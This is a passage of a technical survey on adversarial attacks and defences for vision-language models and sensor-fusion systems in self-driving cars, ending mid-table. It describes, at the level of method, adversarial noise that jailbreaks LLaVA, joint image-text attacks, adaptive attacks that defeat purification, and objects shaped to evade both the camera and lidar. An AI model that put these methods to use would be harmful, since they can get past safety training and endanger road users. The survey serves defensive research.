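The hardened encoders also made jailbreak noise less effective. At a noise strength of 16/255, an optimised image raised the number of harmful requests that LLaVA answered from 12 to 24 out of 40 with the original encoder, but only from 13 to 15 with FARE. Hardening the image encoder cannot prevent the 13 answers that LLaVA gave without any noise.

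### Training on the web from the start

ImageNet covers a narrower range of images than the hundreds of millions of web pictures that CLIP learned from. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on altered web images paired with their own texts, which made it more robust than earlier fine-tuning methods had. Applying the same kind of loss to ImageNet brought no such improvement, so the gain probably came from the web data.

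Wang and colleagues trained an encoder, ΔCLIP, on altered pictures from the beginning. They used about a billion image-text pairs from the web, and training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. Under attack at 4/255 on ImageNet, ΔCLIP was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA and 35.4% for FARE. Its clean accuracy was 74.8%, close to the original CLIP's. On the car models, ΔCLIP scored 88.0% under attack and FARE scored 12.7%, but FARE did better on satellite photographs, with 11.1% to ΔCLIP's 5.0%. ΔCLIP is larger than the encoders it outperformed and takes higher-resolution pictures, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the training.

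Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, made a fairer comparison. They retrained LLaVA separately with the original CLIP encoder, FARE, and an encoder of the same size as CLIP's that had been trained on altered web pictures. Under a strong sequence of attacks at 8/255, the average caption score was 1.1 with CLIP, 13.0 with FARE and 41.6 with the web-trained encoder, a gap that encoder size can't explain. On clean pictures, the scores were 100.3, 87.6 and 96.1 respectively. However, the comparison leaves out FARE's main practical advantage, that its users don't have to retrain the VLM.

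Adversarial training of the language side helped a little more. It raised the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5, and accuracy on questions about pictures from 25.9% to 30.2%. The same training failed on a LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder. Its clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under attack was zero. Wang and colleagues reported a similar failure. If noise can change the encoder's output vectors arbitrarily, the language model probably has nothing stable to learn from.

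All these methods leave CLIP's text encoder as vulnerable as before. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that it should be hardened too, and proposes a method called LEAF.

### Cleaning the input first

Adversarial training requires changing the model's weights. Defenders who can't do that can instead clean the image before it reaches the encoder, which researchers call purification. JPEG compression discards much of the fine detail, where researchers expect the adversarial noise to be. Reducing the bit depth rounds each value to one of a few levels. Diffusion purification adds enough random noise to mask the attacker's pattern, then reconstructs a likely image with a diffusion model, which is an image generator trained to remove noise. Adding too little noise leaves the attack intact, while adding too much allows the generator to add content that wasn't in the original.

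Rounding removes some small changes and enlarges others. With eight evenly spaced levels from 0 to 255, the levels are about 36 apart. Values of 100 and 104 both round to 109, so the change of 4 disappears. But 90 rounds to 73, while 94 rounds to 109. If the values are spread evenly, a rise of 4 moves about one value in nine across a boundary, and each of those jumps by 36. The average rise is still 4, so the linear model's score moves as far as it would without the defence.

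A careless test can make rounding look like a perfect defence. After rounding, the gradient that PGD follows is almost always zero, so the search stalls even though damaging changes exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can get around this by applying it when computing the model's output but ignoring it when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

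Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested compression, reduced bit depth, cropping and two more elaborate ways of rebuilding a picture. Their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks by someone who knew the model but not the transformation. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used both of the tricks described above to design attacks around each transformation. The model's accuracy fell to 0% even with the strongest defence in place and with changes to the picture kept within the smallest limit that Guo's team had considered. These were conventional classifiers, but testing a defence only against attackers who don't know about it would mislead a VLM's developers just as easily.

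Some apparent gains in robustness shrink under a more thorough attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that changes to the text prompt, such as a warning that the picture might contain adversarial noise, made VLMs more robust. When Malik and colleagues repeated this with their stronger sequence of attacks, only marginal gains remained for ordinary models. The choice of attack also made a large difference for FARE in their tests, where its average caption score at 8/255 was 39.0 under a single attack and 13.0 under the sequence.

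### Correction at test time

Other methods try to undo the attack's effect on the encoder's vectors while the system is running. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) uses a counterattack, a second optimised change that pushes the picture's vector away from where the attacker left it. According to *FPT-Noise* (2025), CLIPure purifies the vector instead of the pixels.

Malik and colleagues added random noise to the picture. This raised an ordinary LLaVA's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the hardened models, with little loss on clean pictures. The similarity between the vectors of attacked pictures and those of their clean originals rose from 0.53 to 0.71. They explain that an optimised change puts the picture in an unusual and fragile position, and that random noise tends to move it back. *FPT-Noise*, however, reports that earlier work found attacked pictures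 *more* stable than clean ones under small random noise. Both could be true if attacked pictures withstand small amounts of noise but not larger ones. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and a defence that assumes the wrong response to noise would fail.

Random noise still helped against an attacker who averaged over many noisy copies. However, Malik and colleagues say the gain does not extend to adaptive attackers with full knowledge of the system, and they present the method as a practical defence for a black-box setting. Their "black-box" attacker has the model's weights and gradients and lacks only the details of the defence. A company that also kept its weights secret would be better protected, at least until an attacker worked out the defence.

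### A radius with a proof

Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but it gives a certified defence. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard result in 2019. Suppose a classifier $f$ has two possible answers, "stop sign" and "other". The system makes many copies of the picture $x$, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and returns the answer that $f$ gives for the majority of copies. Let $p$, assumed to be above one half, be the probability that $f$ labels a noisy copy "stop sign". The aim is to find how much an attacker must alter the picture before the majority answer can change.

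Knowing $p$ doesn't tell us which noisy pictures $f$ labels "stop sign", so we have to assume the arrangement that is best for the attacker. For a given change $\delta$, this is a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with "stop sign" on the near side and "other" on the far side. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other arrangement with the same $p$ loses more votes. Only the noise along $\delta$ can then move a copy across the boundary, and that noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. For a share $p$ of the copies to fall on the near side, the boundary must be at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, so a share $p$ of normally distributed values is less than $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations above the mean.

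The attack moves the picture towards the boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$, so the probability of "stop sign" falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as the bracket is positive, which gives the certified radius

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the inverse normal is about 1.28, so $R$ is about 0.64 on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. No change shorter than $R$ can alter the majority, whatever the attacker's method or knowledge.

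The radius is small, however. A change of 4/255 to every value in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has an L2 length of

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \frac{4}{255} \approx 6.1$$

This is more than nine times the radius, so the certificate doesn't cover it. Such a change may still fail to fool the model, but there is no proof that it will. The certificate doesn't even cover turning a single black pixel white, a change of length 1.73.

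More agreement among the noisy copies doesn't close the gap, because the system has to estimate $p$ from a sample. Even if 100,000 copies all agreed, it could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9. More noise would close the gap, but at $p = 0.9$ the required $\sigma$ is about 4.7, nearly five times the whole range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise a sign through that much noise.

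Even $\sigma = 0.5$ is heavy noise for an ordinary encoder. Developers can train the classifier on noisy pictures or put a diffusion model in front of it to remove the noise. The proof still holds with the denoiser added, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as $f$. A VLM answers in sentences, so developers also have to sort its answers into classes before counting the votes across copies.

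### The allowed set, and why a word is outside it

A defender can't ask for the same answer under every possible change, since some changes turn a picture of a stop sign into a picture of a cat, so each defence covers a limited set. Adversarial training defines this set in its inner maximum, and smoothing defines it by a radius. Purification defines it more vaguely, usually as changes to fine detail that the picture can do without. A result for one set may not hold for another. The square of 16 pixels that Botocan and colleagues optimised can have an L2 length of up to 6.9, about the same as noise of 4/255 across the whole picture, but it far exceeds the L-infinity limit that TeCoA and FARE train for. MMCert, a certified defence for models with several inputs, counts the changed elements in each modality instead of measuring how much they changed.

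Attackers can also make the same kind of change larger than the limit used in a defence's training. Wang and colleagues attacked LLaVA at 16/255, four times the limit in FARE's training, to make it produce exact target sentences. The attack's success rate against FARE rose from 0% to 65%. Against TeCoA it was 27%, though they suspect that this model scored better partly because it made less use of the image. A LLaVA built on ΔCLIP, with further adversarial training at 8/255, failed in only 3% of attempts.

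Adding a legible word changes an image far more than a small perturbation limit allows. Black letters covering 600 pixels of a white surface change 1,800 colour values by their full range. That is about 64 times an L-infinity limit of 4/255, and the L2 length of the change is about 42. FARE may preserve CLIP's vulnerability to written words, because it trains the new encoder to reproduce the original encoder's vectors for clean images, including images that contain writing.

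Enlarging the set until it contains the word doesn't solve the problem. A set that large around a photograph of a "30" sign would also contain the same photograph with "80" on the sign, so a model that gave the same answer throughout the set couldn't read speed limits. Purification has the same problem because any cleaning gentle enough to leave real signs readable will also leave false ones readable. Filters for written text and defences against large patches therefore need other ways to tell an attack from ordinary content.

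Training a model to resist even small signal changes can make it worse at reading text in pictures. Schlarmann and colleagues found that LLaVA's accuracy on questions about such text, measured on clean images, fell from 37.1% to 27.6% with FARE and 20.7% with TeCoA, a much steeper relative drop than on general questions. Better training can avoid much of this loss. Malik and colleagues' web-trained encoder scored 39.0%, against 42.9% for the original CLIP in their set-up.

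The noise an attack produces can also resemble writing. When Wang and colleagues attacked their most robust versions of LLaVA, with changes to each pixel value limited to 16/255, parts of the target sentence seemed to appear in the optimised noise, although the search was not set up to produce text.

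## Changing image and text together

TeCoA and FARE harden only CLIP's image encoder, which leaves CLIP vulnerable to attackers who can also change the text that comes with an image. Changing both image and text sometimes does less damage than changing only one, because each change can undo the other's effect.

### How two changes cancel

CLIP scores a caption against a picture by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. In a simplified two-dimensional example, the vectors of a matching pair point in the same direction, so the score is cos 0° = 1. If an attacker turns the image vector by 30 degrees, the score falls to cos 30°, or about 0.87. If they also turn the text vector by 30 degrees in the opposite direction, the score falls to cos 60°, or 0.5. But if they turn both vectors by 30 degrees in the same direction, the score stays at 1, even though the model now represents both inputs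 differently.

Real embedding spaces have hundreds of dimensions, so there are many more directions to turn in. Suppose the attacker turns the image vector by an angle $\theta$ towards a direction $u$ and the text vector by the same angle towards a direction $v$, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and are at right angles to the original vector. The score becomes

$$\cos^2\theta + (u \cdot v)\,\sin^2\theta$$

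At 30 degrees this is $0.75 + 0.25\,(u \cdot v)$, where $u \cdot v$ is 1 if both vectors turn the same way and -1 if they turn in opposite ways. Two directions picked at random in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, which gives a score of about 0.75. Uncoordinated changes should therefore usually lower the score more than a single change does, but less than opposite turns would. They do worse than a single change only if $u \cdot v$ is above about 0.46.

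Some models need the opposite kind of coordination. ALBEF and TCL, two vision-language models from the early 2020s, pass the image and text vectors through a further encoder that produces one joint vector. The attacker wants to push this joint vector as far as possible from where it started, so the two shifts should point the same way. If each shift has length $d$, the angle between them is $\beta$, and the shifts simply add up, the joint vector moves by

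$$2d\cos(\beta/2)$$

If the image change and the text change each cause a shift of length $d$, their combined shift has length $2d$ when the two point in the same direction and $d$ when they are 120 degrees apart. Beyond 120 degrees, the combined shift is smaller than either one alone, so the attacker would do better to change only one input. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, call this a "1+1<1" effect. When they built the two changes independently, the angle between the shifts ranged from 0 to 180 degrees.

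### Co-Attack and its successors

Their own method, Co-Attack, avoids the conflict by making the changes in sequence. It replaces one word of the caption, using a language model's suggestions, so as to move the text's vector as far as possible. It then runs PGD on the image with the altered caption already in place. The text comes first because an attacker can't shift a word slightly along a gradient, whereas the pixels can adapt to whatever the caption has become. Against CLIP, the image search is

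$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 2/255} \; D\big(E_I(x+\delta),\, E_I(x)\big) + \alpha\, D\big(E_I(x+\delta),\, E_T(t')\big)$$

where $E_I$ and $E_T$ are the image and text encoders, $t'$ is the altered caption, $D$ measures how much two vectors differ, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the picture's vector away from its original position, and the second pushes it away from the altered caption. If $\alpha$ is zero, the image search ignores the text.

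Co-Attack assumes that the attacker has the target's weights. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that Co-Attack's success fell steeply when it was transferred to models it had not been built on. The paper traced about half of the failures to pictures having many fitting captions. Noise that pushes a picture away from one caption may push it towards another that the second model also accepts. The paper's method, SGA, therefore works with about five captions for each picture. It changes a word in each caption to move it away from the original picture, then alters the picture so that, at five different sizes, it is far from all the altered captions. Finally, it changes the caption again to move it away from the altered picture.

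In *VLATTACK*, Yin, Ye and colleagues (2023) assume that a company has taken a public model and trained it further on private data. The attacker has the public version and can query the private one. The attacker starts with the image, searching for noise that makes the public model's internal vectors differ at every layer from those the clean image produces. If the private model's answer doesn't change, the attacker restores the clean image and tries replacing words in the text. If that also fails, the attacker combines the two, going through the altered texts one by one and adjusting the noise to each.

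The table gives success rates in per cent. "Separate" means that the experimenters changed both inputs without coordinating them.

| Attack and test | Image only | Text only | Both, separate | Both, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Attack on ALBEF, judging whether a text follows from a picture | 77.3 | – | 70.6 | 79.3 |
| Co-Attack on CLIP, finding a picture's caption | 56.2 | 19.6 | 64.0 | 73.8 |
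| SGA built on ALBEF, used on TCL, finding a picture's caption | 3.1 | 12.6 | 17.6 | 45.4 |
| SGA built on ALBEF, used on CLIP, finding a picture's caption | 9.0 | 29.3 | 31.2 | 33.4 |
| VLAttack on ViLT, answering questions | 65.2 | 17.2 | – | 78.1 |
| VLAttack on BLIP, answering questions | 25.0 | 21.0 | – | 48.8 |

The first row shows cancellation, since the attack scored almost seven points lower when it changed the text as well as the image. This does not always happen. On the same task and model, Zhang, Yi and Sang also tried attacks aimed at the joint vector instead of the final answer. Changing both image and text without coordination then scored 52.7%, compared with 42.3% for changing the image alone. Simpler improvements can also nearly match coordination. When ALBEF had to find a picture's caption, Co-Attack reached 70.6%, and a better search on the image alone reached 70.2%.

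SGA's gain is large between ALBEF and TCL, which have the same architecture, but small between ALBEF and CLIP, where changing one word worked nearly as well as the full procedure. Co-Attack reached only 23.6% on CLIP, less than the word change alone. Coordinating the image and text changes apparently fitted the attack so closely to ALBEF that it worked less well on other models. SGA's altered pictures also had a limited effect on a different task, captioning with BLIP. The captions scored 116.0 on a common measure of agreement with human captions, down from 133.3 for clean pictures.

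VLAttack's figures are harder to interpret, because an attack counts as successful if it works at any stage. On ViLT, the separate success rates of the image and text attacks add up to 82.4%, so these two attacks could account for the entire 78.1% if they succeeded on mostly different examples. On BLIP, the separate rates add up to only 46.1%, so the combined stage must have contributed at least a few of the successes. Yin and colleagues also tested the combined stage directly. Adjusting the noise to each altered text worked better than pairing each text with the existing noise.

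Any changed answer counted as a success, which is a generous criterion. The team showed crowdworkers 650 of ViLT's answers to attacked inputs, along with the original pictures and questions, and the workers called 44% of the answers definitely wrong and 47% definitely correct. Short texts make the criterion even less reliable. Object descriptions in one of the test sets average 3.6 words, and replacing one word can easily change which object the description fits. A model that then points to a different object may have understood the new text correctly.

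### One pair of changes for every input

Co-Attack, SGA and VLAttack compute new changes for every picture. Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, instead look for one image change $\delta_v$ and one text change $\delta_t$ that work on any picture and any question. The aim is to make a VLM reply with a fixed phrase, usually "I am sorry". The image change is a small texture, repeated like tiles across the picture. The text change doesn't replace any words. It adds a list of numbers to the vectors that the model computes from the words. The limits are

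$$\|\delta_v\|_\infty \le \epsilon_v, \qquad \|\delta_t\|_2 \le 0.5$$

The paper gives $\epsilon_v$ as 8/255 in its description of the attack and 16/255 in its implementation details. This difference greatly affects how visible the image changes are and probably how often the attack succeeds.

The search minimises the average of

$$L + \lambda R, \qquad R = \big\|\nabla_{\delta_v} L \cdot \nabla_{\delta_t} L\big\|^2$$

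over many pictures and questions. Here $L$ is small when the model is likely to give the target reply, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The attacker estimates the gradients by adding random noise to each change and observing how $L$ responds. Fang and colleagues intend $R$ to align the two gradients so that the image and text changes reinforce each other, but the printed formula would not do this. $R$ is never negative, and it is smallest when the product of the gradients is zero. Minimising it therefore drives the gradients towards right angles. Squaring also removes the sign, so $R$ can't distinguish gradients that agree from gradients that oppose each other. There is a more basic difficulty too. The image gradient has one entry for each pixel value and the text gradient has one for each number in the text vectors, and the formula doesn't specify how to multiply lists of different lengths. The code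 may do something more sensible than the formula.

The main results are similarity scores between the model's reply and the target phrase, not success rates. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and unattacked models already score between about 0.34 and 0.47. The table shows results for LLaVA on pictures generated with DALL-E 3, including versions of the attack with one part removed.

| Attack on LLaVA | Similarity to the target reply |
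|---|---|
| None | 0.424 |
| Full attack | 0.872 |
| Full attack without joint optimisation | 0.793 |
| Full attack without the text change | 0.693 |
| Full attack without the image change | 0.681 |
| Earlier image-only attack, no texture constraint | 0.822 |
| Earlier image-only attack, with texture constraint | 0.792 |

Adding the text change seems to raise the score by 0.18, from 0.693 to 0.872. But both earlier image-only attacks scored much higher than this method's own image-only version, and 0.872 is only 0.05 above the better of them. In the same table, joint optimisation adds 0.08, but the experiment removes it as a whole, so there is no separate figure for $R$, the part that Fang and colleagues present as their main innovation.

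The paper also reports that examples built on LLaVA transferred to commercial models, with success rates of 41% on Gemini 2.0, 38% on GPT-4o and 50% on Claude 3.5. An earlier attack, CroPA, reached at most 9% on these models. Users of these services send words, not vectors, so it is unclear how the text change could have been part of the attack. One sentence in the paper first describes the text change as applied only during the search, which would make the finished attack an image attack, but then describes the final attack as applying it to every question.

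### Who controls both inputs

The paper calls the attack black-box and assumes the attacker has no access to the model's confidence scores. But $L$ is computed from the probability of the target reply, and changing the text's vectors requires access to the inside of the model. Someone who types a question can produce only the vectors that correspond to actual words, and a point 0.5 away from them usually doesn't correspond to any text. An attacker who can change the vectors inside a company's model has little need for an adversarial example.

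Co-Attack, SGA and VLAttack use real words, but whether an attacker can choose those words depends on the system. When someone photographs a menu and asks an assistant what is in the soup, a malicious restaurant controls the menu but not the question. In a car, the developer writes the standing instructions. VLAttack's question-answering tests assume that the attacker can reword the user's question, which isn't realistic for most assistants.

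Attackers control both the image and the text when the system processes content they publish. The author of a web page chooses its pictures and text, and a seller writes the title and description that go with a product photo. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, by Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), mentions systems that take in such content, including assistants that read e-mail, programs that summarise web pages, and recommender systems that draw on many users' uploads.

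Published attacks often have the wrong goal for someone who controls both the image and the text. Co-Attack and SGA drive a matching picture and caption apart, which could help someone hide a post from a filter that reads both, but would make a seller's own product harder to find. Someone who wants to pass off an old photograph as a picture of today's flood needs the picture and text to appear to match. Zhang, Yi and Sang tested only matching pairs, so their success rates don't measure how easily an attacker could make a false pair look true. The one-word limit on text changes is also odd for someone who writes the whole page, because they can add a false caption without any optimisation.

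### Moving one input onto another

To create an adversarial illusion, an attacker needs to control only one input. The method is the encoder attack described earlier, except that the target comes from another modality. For example, an attacker might alter a picture so that its vector is close to a sentence's vector. The altered vector can then mislead any program that uses it, including programs the attacker doesn't know about.

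Zhang, Jha and colleagues altered pictures so that ImageBind, an encoder that places pictures, texts, sounds and thermal images in one embedding space, would match them to false labels. Unaltered pictures and their correct labels had an average similarity of only 0.29. With changes limited to 1/255 of the pixel value range, the altered pictures had an average similarity of 0.57 to randomly chosen false labels, and ImageBind gave 93% of them the false label. At 16/255 the similarity was 0.96 and every attempt succeeded. A false pair can match far better than a true one because ordinary training leaves pictures and texts some distance apart, while the attacker searches for changes that bring the picture closer to the chosen text.

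The illusions also worked on sounds and thermal images. With perturbations of 8/255, ImageBind classified every thermal image of a person as a street and every street as a person. Transfer depended on the encoder's architecture. Illusions built on one public version of CLIP fooled ImageBind every time but almost never fooled encoders of a different type, until the researchers optimised against two versions of CLIP at once. They also attacked Titan, a commercial encoder from Amazon whose weights are secret. They built illusions on public encoders and refined them by querying Titan, which succeeded for 42% of pictures at about a dollar per picture.

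### Training on both inputs and checking their agreement

One defence against coordinated attacks is to extend adversarial training to text. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024) proposes MMCoA, which trains both of CLIP's encoders by matching altered pictures to clean texts and clean pictures to altered texts. Under Co-Attack with 100 search steps, MMCoA did better than TeCoA both at labelling pictures and at matching them with captions.

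Illusions change only one input, so defenders can try to clean it. JPEG compression reduced the success rate of illusions on ImageBind from 100% to 5%, but it rose again to 88% when Zhang, Jha and colleagues included an approximation of JPEG in the search. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) use a generative model to produce several cleaned versions of the input and combine the results into a consensus. They report that this brings the success rate on ImageBind close to zero. Because attackers can adapt to JPEG compression, the most important test of such a defence is whether it withstands an attack optimised through the generative model.

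A system could also check whether its inputs agree, for example by rejecting any picture and caption whose similarity is below a threshold. This should work well against Co-Attack and SGA, which succeed by making a matching pair look mismatched. It is useless against an attacker who turns both vectors the same way. In the two-dimensional example, the similarity would still be 1, so the check would accept the pair as untampered. A car that compares its camera with its laser sensor faces the same danger.

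An illusion should pass the check too, because a picture with 0.96 similarity to a false caption looks like an excellent match. Treating anything far above 0.29 as suspicious could catch that picture but miss other illusions. When Zhang, Jha and colleagues attacked ImageBind through queries alone and stopped as soon as the label changed, the false pairs had an average similarity of 0.26, about the same as real ones, and the attack still succeeded 98% of the time.

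## Whether a second sensor protects the first

The redundancy argument for using several sensors is that an attacker who fools the camera still has to fool another sensor, such as a laser scanner (lidar) or radar. For example, a printed pattern on a stalled lorry can change what a camera records, but lidar should still find the lorry in the same place because it measures distance by timing the return of its own light pulses. Radar does the same with radio waves, less sharply but also in fog and rain.

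Suppose an attack hides an obstacle from the camera 90% of the time, while the laser misses 1% of obstacles for unrelated reasons. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports something, the attack succeeds only about 0.9% of the time. This assumes that the car acts on the sensor that is right, and that the two sensors don't fail for a common reason. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe the usual reasoning in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, which is that as long as one sensor is intact, some possible fusion algorithm could always rely on it. That may well be true, but the algorithm in a given car may not do so, or may be unable to tell which sensor is intact.

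### How fusion spreads an error

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of fusion. Early fusion joins raw data or low-level features, for example by adding radar distances to an image as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. Mid-level fusion gives each sensor its own encoder and merges the resulting vectors. Late fusion processes each sensor's data separately until near the end and often combines finished predictions. However, *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) calls the merging of vectors early fusion.

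With early fusion, a corrupted camera image enters the calculation at the first layer, and the network never computes anything from the other sensor alone that could serve as a check. With mid-level fusion, the other sensor's vectors stay clean until they are merged with the camera's. In the simplest case, the network then adds a camera term and a lidar term. If the lidar contributes +3 towards "pedestrian" and the attack moves the camera's contribution from +2 to −6, the total falls from 5 to −3 and the network misses the pedestrian. Ordinary training does little to limit the camera's contribution, because in ordinary data a very strong camera signal is usually right.

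Late fusion has the same problem if it averages scores. If three sensors give scores of 3, 3 and −9, the average is −1, so the one wrong sensor outweighs the two correct ones. Counting one vote per sensor would give the right answer here. Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, instead use hand-written rules to match and prioritise detections from separate camera and laser models.

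Any rule for combining two sensors has to handle an object that only one of them detects. If the car brakes for such an object, an attacker can fake an obstacle by fooling one sensor but must fool both to hide a real one. If the car ignores it, the reverse is true. In *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on driving perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) warn that the fusion logic itself becomes a target. They cite the "frustum attack" of Hallyburton and colleagues, which exploits the step that matches laser points to objects in the camera image. A camera measures an object's direction much better than its distance, so false laser points at the wrong distance can still match a real car in the image.

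### One false input among several

In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested three-input models by attacking one input and leaving the other two clean. One model recognised kitchen activities from video frames, motion and sound. Choosing from 126 verbs and 331 nouns, it named the right action in 30.2% of clean clips. An attack on any one of the three inputs reduced this to 0.0%, and averaging the scores of three separate models did no better. Noise optimised against a single-input model also worked on the fused model, so the attacker didn't need to know how the model combined its inputs or what the other inputs contained.

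Cheng and colleagues attacked six models that detect objects from camera and laser data, changing only the camera images. Laser-only models clearly outperform camera-only ones at this task, so the camera is the less important sensor. To find the weak parts of the image, the researchers first optimised a change to the whole image together with a mask that controlled its strength at each place. They penalised the mask for being large, so it stayed strong only where changes did the most harm. These places were mostly the objects themselves for four of the models, but covered the whole scene for the two models named BEVFusion, which were built by different teams.

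A patch on the road disrupted both BEVFusion models. It cut average precision (a 0-to-1 measure of detection accuracy) from 0.824 to 0.353 on one and from 0.886 to 0.553 on the other. It barely affected the other four models. A patch on the target object worked against all six fusion models and lowered the object's detection score by 79% on average, from 0.728 to 0.156. The score fell by 90% on a camera-only model in the same test, so clean laser data reduced the attack's effect only slightly. The road patch was optimised for one place with the car standing still, and both attacks used the models' gradients.

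For a physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed pedestrians and a printed patch on a closed road. They arranged the scene to match 30 frames from a driving dataset and combined the new photographs with the dataset's laser data. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The patch still worked after being printed and photographed, but no laser scanned it. A flat sheet would probably change the laser data very little, so reusing the dataset's laser data seems reasonable.

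Radar doesn't seem to protect the camera either. Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar models with eight camera attacks, including blur and an extra lens in front of the camera, and three attacks on the radar data. None of the attacks required access to the models' weights. Even moderate camera attacks severely damaged both object detection and distance estimates, while the radar attacks did much less harm, especially to detection. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the models' heavy dependence on dense image features and partly to how the models filter and weight sparse radar points. This also makes radar a poor safeguard, because if false radar data barely change the output, correct radar data can't do much to repair it when the camera is wrong.

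Models that combine sound and video have the same weakness. *SoundBreak* (2026) reports that optimised noise added only to the audio degraded the answers of three audio-video-language models. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) describes one attack that makes the sound and picture inconsistent and another that exploits the similarity between successive moments of a clip. It also proposes a form of adversarial training for both inputs, which made its models considerably more robust.

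### One object that evades camera and laser

Cao and colleagues challenged the other assumption, that two sensors won't fail together. A sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, and a laser aimed at the scanner adds false points without any known effect on a camera-based detector. Running two such attacks at once would require precise timing. A single change to an object's shape affects both sensors, because it moves the points where the laser pulses land and alters the shading and outline in the camera image.

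Cao and colleagues start with a digital mesh of an ordinary traffic cone and move its corner points by up to 2 cm along each axis. At each step they compute what the camera and the laser sensor would record, and adjust the shape to lower the combined confidence of both detection models. The laser model divides space into cells and counts the points in each one. Because these counts change only in jumps and give no useful gradient for the search, the researchers replace each jump with a steep but smooth curve.

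An attack counted as successful only if both models missed the object. No hand-written fusion rule can recover from that, since neither model has produced a detection to fuse. Each object was inserted 7 metres ahead of the car in 100 recorded driving scenes. The attack succeeded 100% of the time for cones and benches and 91% to 97% of the time for a child's toy car. Random dents of about the same average size worked 8% of the time. When changes to the cone were limited to half a centimetre, the attack still succeeded 76% of the time. Objects made for one pair of models fooled other pairs about 75% of the time on average, although designing them required full knowledge of the models they were made for.

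The physical tests covered parts of the system separately:

| Test | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size cube, laser scanner on a real car | Detected in 84 of 99 scans | Detected in 1 of 108 scans |
| Cone at 1:6.67 scale, phone camera and laser scanner | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed by both models at 18 of 20 positions |
| Simulated car running Apollo at 30 km/h | No collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

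The team lost access to the car before it could add the camera, and because of cost and safety concerns it never drove a real car towards the object with both sensors running. The results still undermine the calculation at the start of this section. Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the failures are unrelated, and here the attacker designed a single shape to cause both.

Adding radar might make the attack harder, but Cao and colleagues point out that an altered shape can change radar echoes too. Khan and colleagues cite later work by Zhu and colleagues on objects that interfere with camera, laser and radar together. Of the defences Cao's team tried, smoothing the sensor data worked best. It cut the attack's success rate with the altered cone from 100% to 66% without making the ordinary cone harder to detect. Retraining one camera model on altered benches cut the success rate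 for benches to 69%. The team didn't test attacks adapted to the smoothing, which might succeed more than 66% of the time.

Cao and colleagues tested only systems with hand-written fusion rules. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to learned fusion and to detectors that remember earlier measurements. Memory is another kind of redundancy, because an object the detector misses in the current frame may still have left evidence in previous ones. Two of the three target detectors combine camera images with the current laser sweep and nine or ten earlier ones. The third uses only cameras but keeps a running memory of the scene.

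Cui and colleagues build a traffic cone from many small coloured discs and calculate how it would have looked from the car's position at each earlier moment. They use gradients to adjust the colours and, for the two fusion detectors, also choose among slightly deformed shapes. They report that this effectively suppressed detection of the cone by all three detectors. For the camera-only detector, tracing gradients back through its memory worked better than optimising for the current frame alone. The experiment was entirely digital. They inserted the cone into recorded scenes and optimised a separate version for each detector, so the results don't establish that such a cone would work on a road.

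### Finding the input that disagrees

When an attacker changes only one of several inputs, the false one should disagree with the rest. Yang and colleagues train a small network to find it. The network receives the vectors from all $k$ encoders and gives $k+1$ probabilities, one for each input being false and one for all of them being clean. The model also has $k+1$ ways of combining the vectors. Each of the first $k$ leaves out one input, and the last uses everything. The result passed on to the rest of the model is

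$$z_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i\, e_i(z_1, \dots, z_k)$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_k$ are the encoders' vectors, $o_i$ are the probabilities and $e_i$ are the combinations. If the network is 90% sure that the sound is false, 90% of the weight goes to the combination without sound. The developers train the new parts on clean inputs and on inputs altered by PGD, and leave the encoders as they were. This avoids the cost of adversarial training for the whole model.

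The table shows some of the results under adaptive white-box attacks. The figures are accuracy in per cent, except for cars, where they are average precision multiplied by 100. The last column gives the score of a model that never receives the attacked input, which is roughly the best score that a perfect detector of false inputs could achieve.

| Task and attacked input | Ordinary fusion, clean | Ordinary fusion, attacked | With the defence, attacked | Attacked input left out |
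|---|---|---|---|---|
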